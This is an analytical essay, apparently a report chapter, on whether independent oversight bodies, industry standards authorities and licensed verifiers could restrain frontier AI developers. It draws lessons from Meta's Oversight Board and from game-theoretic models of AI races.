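In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and Board member, recalled in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that members feared Hun Sen might expel Facebook from the country or shut down the internet there. Meta still took the video down, but it declined to follow the Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts.

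Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). Yoshino says Meta has always complied with the binding decisions. Complying was often easy, because many of the decisions concerned obvious mistakes that Meta was happy to correct.

The share of the Board's advice that Meta has followed is harder to determine. The Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, states that Meta has implemented 75% of the recommendations. But Yoshino and Lemos give roughly the same figure for recommendations Meta adopted "either whole or in part", and the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* reports 74%, counting "implementation or progress". In its own reports, Meta calls a recommendation complete even if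 it carried out only part of it.

Of the 89 recommendations in an appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and 2 as needing no further updates. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations in all by then, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). It had presumably finished with most of those not in the appendix earlier. The 75% may be a fair measure of Meta's willingness to engage, but much of the work was unfinished.

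Yoshino nevertheless thinks the Board's recommendations have had more effect than its rulings. A recommendation can change how Meta treats millions of posts, rather than the single post a ruling may correct. After the Board argued that an Iranian protest slogan literally meaning "death to Khamenei" was political rhetoric, Meta allowed it during the protests. Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts, according to the Board's report.

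This difference between rulings and advice might be smaller for AI. Meta's users publish billions of posts a day, so the Oversight Board can rule on only a tiny fraction. A frontier developer releases perhaps a dozen important models a year, and an independent body could rule on every one. That body would still need to influence policy, because decisions about training and internal use come up far more often than releases.

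### What critics and members of the Board think AI companies should learn

Douek (2024) emphasised in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the Board has "no formal legal authority" in any ordinary sense, and that its decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. She credited it with real independence and with reforms that campaigners had sought for years, but thought it avoided the hardest questions. In 2021, for example, it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but sent the decision about how long it should last back to the company. She also criticised the Board for tracking whether Meta adopted its recommendations without finding out whether users were better off. A 29% rise in posts is some evidence on this, though it doesn't show that the posts did any good.

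Meta can also keep important decisions away from the Board. In 2022, it asked for advice on handling posts about the war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request, citing safety concerns. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* described critics' fear that Facebook would decide for itself once the stakes were high enough, but said Russia's threats against employees had left the company with few good options. In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on immigration and gender identity. In April, the Board complained that Meta had acted "hastily". In Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025), Ben Wyskida, a spokesman for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of critics, said Meta's Board members should resign en masse because the company had ignored them.

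In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) complained about Meta's handling of elections. Meta had wrongly removed an account belonging to the American protest movement No Kings and restricted advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked for public measures of how well such enforcement worked, but four years later Meta still hadn't produced them.

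Funding has become another weakness. Meta placed $280 million in an irrevocable trust for the Board, according to Lawfare, so it can't take the money back if it dislikes a decision. But the trust protects only money Meta has already paid in. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut its support significantly, expected to cut it again in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop. It was also referring fewer cases. In May, Meta added $13 million to keep the Board going through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, whereas in 2024 it had promised at least $30 million a year. Without a full endowment, members may be free to rule against Meta this year but still worry about whether the Board will exist in 2029.

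Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies that make binding decisions and publish their reasons. They recommend that each body have irrevocable funding and members from around the world, who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. Each body should also have a defined remit, a duty to act, and a right to a public response even when it only gives advice. By these standards, they find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but opaque. Its governing agreement isn't public, and its trustees serve one-year terms, which are short for a role meant to take a long view.

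They also want a standard that the company can't change for its own convenience. The Board uses international human rights law, which governments wrote for other purposes over several decades. AI has no comparable body of law on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. A developer could commit itself to a written limit instead, as Yoshino and Lemos allow, but the protection would then depend on how hard the limit is to change. An outside standard may also give less guidance than expected. Douek thought the Board's use of human rights law was shallow and gave little idea of how members would decide the next case.

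Kevin Frazier raised a different objection with Yoshino, arguing that few people have the knowledge and time to judge a major decision about AI, whereas it doesn't take much expertise to see that a post urging transgender people to kill themselves should come down. Yoshino mainly defended the structure in reply, but a structure can't supply expertise by itself. Another common criticism is that a private board helps a company avoid regulation. Yoshino said he had seen no evidence that Meta's board had slowed any law, including the European Union's Digital Services Act. He is defending his own institution, and nobody can observe what legislators would have done without it, but the European law did pass while the Board was operating.

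Yoshino doesn't expect AI companies to set up anything similar until they face a crisis on the scale of Facebook's in 2018. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the creation of Meta's Board, said other platforms had told her they didn't need one because their reputations weren't suffering as Meta's was. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators into their companies. The evaluators would get access to information, which Meta's Board often lacks, but no power to make binding decisions.

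### Which conditions did each case have?

The five cases show that an oversight body doesn't always need the power to overrule companies, and that having it isn't always enough. Gujarat's auditors and the drug-trial committees lacked that power but still changed what companies did, though regulators also had power over those companies. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but approved it, and two of the planes later crashed. Because the cases were chosen for their differences, they can't show which condition matters most.

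| Case | Measurable outcome | Access to data | Secure funding | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks | Yes, inflation | Yes, from official statistics and their own economists | Often; the Federal Reserve has its own income | Yes, over interest rates |
| Gujarat's auditors after the reform | Yes, emissions | Yes, they took the measurements | Yes, a common pool for the length of the experiment | No, but the regulator could penalise factories |
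| The FAA and the 737 MAX | Partly; crashes are rare and come too late | No, Boeing withheld crucial results | Public money for the FAA, but Boeing paid the representatives | Yes, over certification |
| Drug-trial committees | Yes, deaths and illness in comparable groups | Yes, before the company | Usually from the company, for one trial | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Partly; it can count posts but not easily the good they do | Only what Meta provides | Through 2028 | Over individual posts, by Meta's promise |

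## Does delegation help if rivals do not delegate?

Meta's Oversight Board can make Meta remove a video but can't stop the video from spreading on another company's platform. An oversight body at an AI developer has the same limit. If it holds back a model that could help someone attack a power grid, a rival may release a similar model a month later. The rival may also speed up or slow down its own work because of the delay, so the value of one developer's oversight body depends partly on how other developers respond.

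### Hiring a manager to influence a rival

Economists call it strategic delegation when a company appoints someone with different preferences partly to change what its rivals do. *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (John Vickers, 1985) and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, 1987) study owners who hire managers with goals other than profit.

For example, suppose two companies make the same product at a cost of 3 per unit, and the price is 15 minus the total number of units. If both maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one owner pays her manager according to revenue, so he ignores costs. He makes 6 units, and the rival, expecting a lower price, cuts its output to 3. Paying the manager for revenue instead of profit therefore raises the first company's profit to 18 and lowers the rival's to 9.

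The rival's owner can do the same. If both managers pursue revenue, each company makes 5 units and earns only 10. Fershtman and Judd found that the incentive reverses when companies compete by setting prices. An owner then gains from a manager who is reluctant to undercut, because the rival responds by charging more. In both cases, delegation works only if the rival knows what the manager wants and believes that the owner won't quietly change it.

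A cautious oversight body can influence rivals even if the developer set it up only to keep a promise. Suppose two developers each improve their models at a speed of 6.67, and one developer's body cuts that developer's speed to 4. The table shows two ways the rival might respond.

| How the rival sets its speed | Rival's new speed | Combined speed (13.33 before) | Speed of the faster developer (6.67 before) |
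|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minus half of the first developer's speed | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 3.33 plus half of the first developer's speed | 5.33 | 9.33 | 5.33 |

In the top row, the rival sees a chance to win customers and speeds up, which undoes half of the cut. In the bottom row, the rival is less afraid of falling behind and slows down, so a cut of 2.67 reduces the combined speed by 4. The rows differ even more if the danger comes mainly from the most capable model. In that case, the body's caution increases the danger in the top row, because the faster developer now moves at 8 instead of 6.67.

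### Which response fits AI?

Delegation could help or hurt if rivals do not delegate. A developer that delays a model loses customers to its rival, and their money helps the rival pay for a larger training run. But a rival that is racing mainly out of fear can relax when the developer slows down.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half. Unsafe development also brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, though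 the evidence for this was weaker.

This fits the bottom row of the table, where one side's caution encourages the other's. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern only after their planned tests had not shown the effect they expected. Players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin both developers and many other people.

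Real developers have behaved in mixed ways. Altman matched Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators into the company, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model. Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause partly because it didn't expect careless rivals to stop.

### Two companies facing one disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The companies are safe while the more capable one stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a company's profit grows at a rate α as its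 own AI improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves.

The companies are racing if both always go at full speed, and pacing if both advance together with safety knowledge. Let λ be the rate at which racing brings disaster, averaged in a suitable way over the race. Fudenberg and Koh found three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't settle into permanent pacing.
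- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they can settle into either racing or pacing.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can settle into pacing, but constant racing is no longer stable.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each company gets when both race. If the danger is smaller than that, both prefer to race. The upper limit is what a company gives up by slowing down alone, and it is higher because the rival's progress continues to hurt the company. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, λ is 0.9 and a company with a small lead considers slowing down although its rival will race regardless. It would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit rate if it slowed down, compared with 0.3448 if it raced at once. So it races, even though both companies would be better off if both paced.

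Fudenberg and Koh don't model oversight bodies, but they note that pacing would be easier if the companies counted harm to society. A body that does so acts roughly as if λ were larger. If the true λ is 0.4, both companies race. If each had a body that considered a disaster twice as bad as the lost profits, the bodies would act as if λ were 0.8 and could settle into pacing. A single such body couldn't bring about pacing, because the rival would still prefer racing. Once the rival pulled ahead, the body's caution would no longer reduce the danger, which in this model depends only on the leader.

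A body of very cautious members could also tempt a rival to race if it is known to forbid speeding up under any circumstances. When λ is between the two limits, a company may pace only because it expects its rival to start racing if it doesn't. With the same α, β and g and a constant λ of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company. Racing is worth 0.34 if the rival responds immediately, but 0.42 if the rival never responds. The members could say in advance that they would relax certain limits if a rival broke them, but people might doubt such a threat from members chosen for their caution.

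Companies also need to notice when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company can build a lasting lead before anyone reacts. In the example where λ is 0.9, pacing continues if a company's progress stays hidden for no more than about 0.6 units of time, and the limit falls to about 0.2 if λ is 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR's, could help rivals notice sooner. METR's team at Anthropic might also reassure OpenAI's overseers, if Anthropic let the team report how capable the company's unreleased models were.

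A body can also help by speeding up the growth of safety knowledge, without slowing any developer down. If safety knowledge advanced at ¾ instead of ½, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant λ of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. Members who can't restrain a rival might still persuade their own developer to publish its safety research.

### What can one of three developers achieve?

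*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race among three developers. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always uses 5% of its computing power for safety and chooses how much to use for making its AI more capable. Finishing the race earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have.

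Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Gan measures danger in points, a running total of monthly risk. If one rule bound all three developers, a reduction of 0.25 points would make up for the delayed profits. A developer acting alone would require a reduction of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger it creates, which raises the requirement to 0.75, and the fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5.

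| Who slows down | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One developer, moderately | 10%; its rivals spend 46% | 68% |
| One developer, almost completely | 0.06%; its rivals spend 35% | 57% |
| All three, because speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |
| All three, under a common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 47% |

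In Gan's model, rivals slow down when one developer does, but not by much. A developer that almost stops achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. But if one of three developers slows down slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without it. If it is worth less, they speed up. The model can therefore produce either row of the earlier table.

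If each developer had an oversight body that ignored the commercial prize, as OpenAI's directors are supposed to, the fourth row suggests that the risk would fall to 12% without any common rule. If only one developer had such a body, the risk would be between 57% and 65%. Covering every developer seems to matter more than having them share a single body.

Gan's figures describe a scenario and don't predict what will happen. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that developers would choose to spend 50% on capability, so the model isn't evidence that real developers race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%. The largest benefits require developers to stop almost all capability research for years, which few bodies would order. The row with at most a year's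 delay is probably a better guide to what a common body could achieve.

### Who would appoint, pay and have the power to block?

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. On December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to "aim" for the board committees to meet by January 31.

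Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before by speeding up. Even if the audits led each of the three developers to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, they would put all the rest into capability, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. But Gan doesn't model the audits themselves, so these figures leave out any reduction in risk from an auditor finding a serious flaw and persuading a developer to fix it.

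Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also planning a body of their own, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI said on September 15 that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No announcement from them appears to confirm claims that it has already started work.

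The companies modelled the Standards Authority on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can expel a member, and a firm generally can't do business with the public unless it belongs. FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stan reported that the companies first wanted federal oversight for their authority too, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. Without a law that requires membership, a developer could leave the Standards Authority just before a decision it expected to lose.

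Amodei's proposed federal agency could block a release, a power that the authority may lack. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, who stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, favours a wider reach and has called for international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The call does not specify who would write or enforce them.

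| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can block a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company hires its auditor and forms its board committee | Each company | Only the company itself | Signed; first deadlines at the end of December |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The founding companies are considering candidates for chief executive | Not announced; probably its members | Powers not set out | Planned |
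| Amodei's federal agency | Government | Probably taxpayers or fees | The agency | Proposal |
| Licensed private verifiers | Government licenses them; developers choose one | Usually the developer | Depends on the law; a verifier can at least refuse to certify | Proposals |
| Hassabis's international standards | Open | Open | Open | Proposal |

### Should developers choose their own verifier?

The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 are proposals for licensed private verifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate the verifiers and given developers they certified some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Supporters expect verifiers to compete by inventing better and cheaper tests, while a single government tester would have less reason to improve.

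Critics worry that verifiers will compete by being lenient. A developer wants a certificate quickly, especially if it brings legal protection, and can switch to another verifier if the first asks too many questions. A licence sets a minimum standard, but it may not stop verifiers from lowering their own standards toward it.

This drift could be hard to see. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a verifier that catches 80% of the dangerous ones passes 86.5% of all models, and one that catches 40% passes 88.5%. A regulator comparing these pass rates would see little difference, even though the more lenient verifier passes three times as many dangerous models.

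One remedy is for the regulator to assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Another is to test the verifiers on models with planted dangers, publish how many each one found, and withdraw the licences of those that missed too many. These remedies can preserve competition if the regulator sends more work to verifiers that find more of the planted dangers. Verifiers would then have a reason to develop better tests, without having to please the companies they examine.

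Letting developers choose their verifier is less harmful when the verifier only advises an independent body. That body could commission a second opinion or ignore a certificate from a verifier it didn't trust. If the certificate gives a developer permission to release or protection in court, the developer gains much more from being able to choose a lenient verifier.

### The case against a common body

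If a single release is enough to cause a catastrophe, one common body can be safer than a separate body for each developer, even though it can make the same mistake for every developer at once. Suppose any body has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a certain dangerous kind of model. If three developers have separate bodies that err independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one developer releases such a model. If they share one body, the chance is 20%.

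The argument is stronger when the body wrongly blocks something useful. If each body has a 20% chance of refusing a valuable medical model, three separate bodies would all refuse it less than 1% of the time, whereas a common body would keep it from everyone 20% of the time. In practice the difference would be smaller, because separate bodies would use many of the same tests and make some of the same mistakes. Allowing appeals to a second panel could also reduce the risk that a common body wrongly blocks a model.

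Large developers could also use a common body to keep out new competitors. A safety case that costs $5 million would take 0.01% of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% at one that earns $50 million. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. This is a particular concern for the Standards Authority because three leading developers would found it. The Authority could limit the harm by applying its costly requirements only to the most capable models and giving smaller companies a say in the rules.

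In Gan's model, however, less competition makes the race safer. With two developers instead of three, the risk falls from 75% to 53%, and with four it rises to 81%. Established companies might welcome this argument for selfish reasons even if it is correct, so outsiders should check whether a rule reduces danger or only competition. Gan also notes that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and would treat standards for safety and pace separately from agreements on prices or output.

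An agency that could block any model would also give whoever controlled it power over the whole industry. A president might press it to approve a friendly company's model or to delay a critic's. Fixed terms and court review would help, but the attempts to remove Lisa Cook and pressure Jerome Powell show that even the Federal Reserve's legal protections don't prevent such pressure. Politicians can also leave a body without power, as the failure of the draft executive order suggests.

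The body may have no power over developers abroad. In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down their systems if things go wrong. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the governments of the United States and China hadn't signed, and neither had Google or Meta. It also wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises. The National reported that Britain also wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of willing countries.

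If the leading foreign developer is eight months behind, a national body can still delay a model for several months before a foreign company catches up. Governments could also ban the sale of uncertified models in their markets, which would give foreign companies a reason to accept the same tests. A sales ban wouldn't restrain a military programme that has no customers, or remove copies of a model whose weights somebody has already published.
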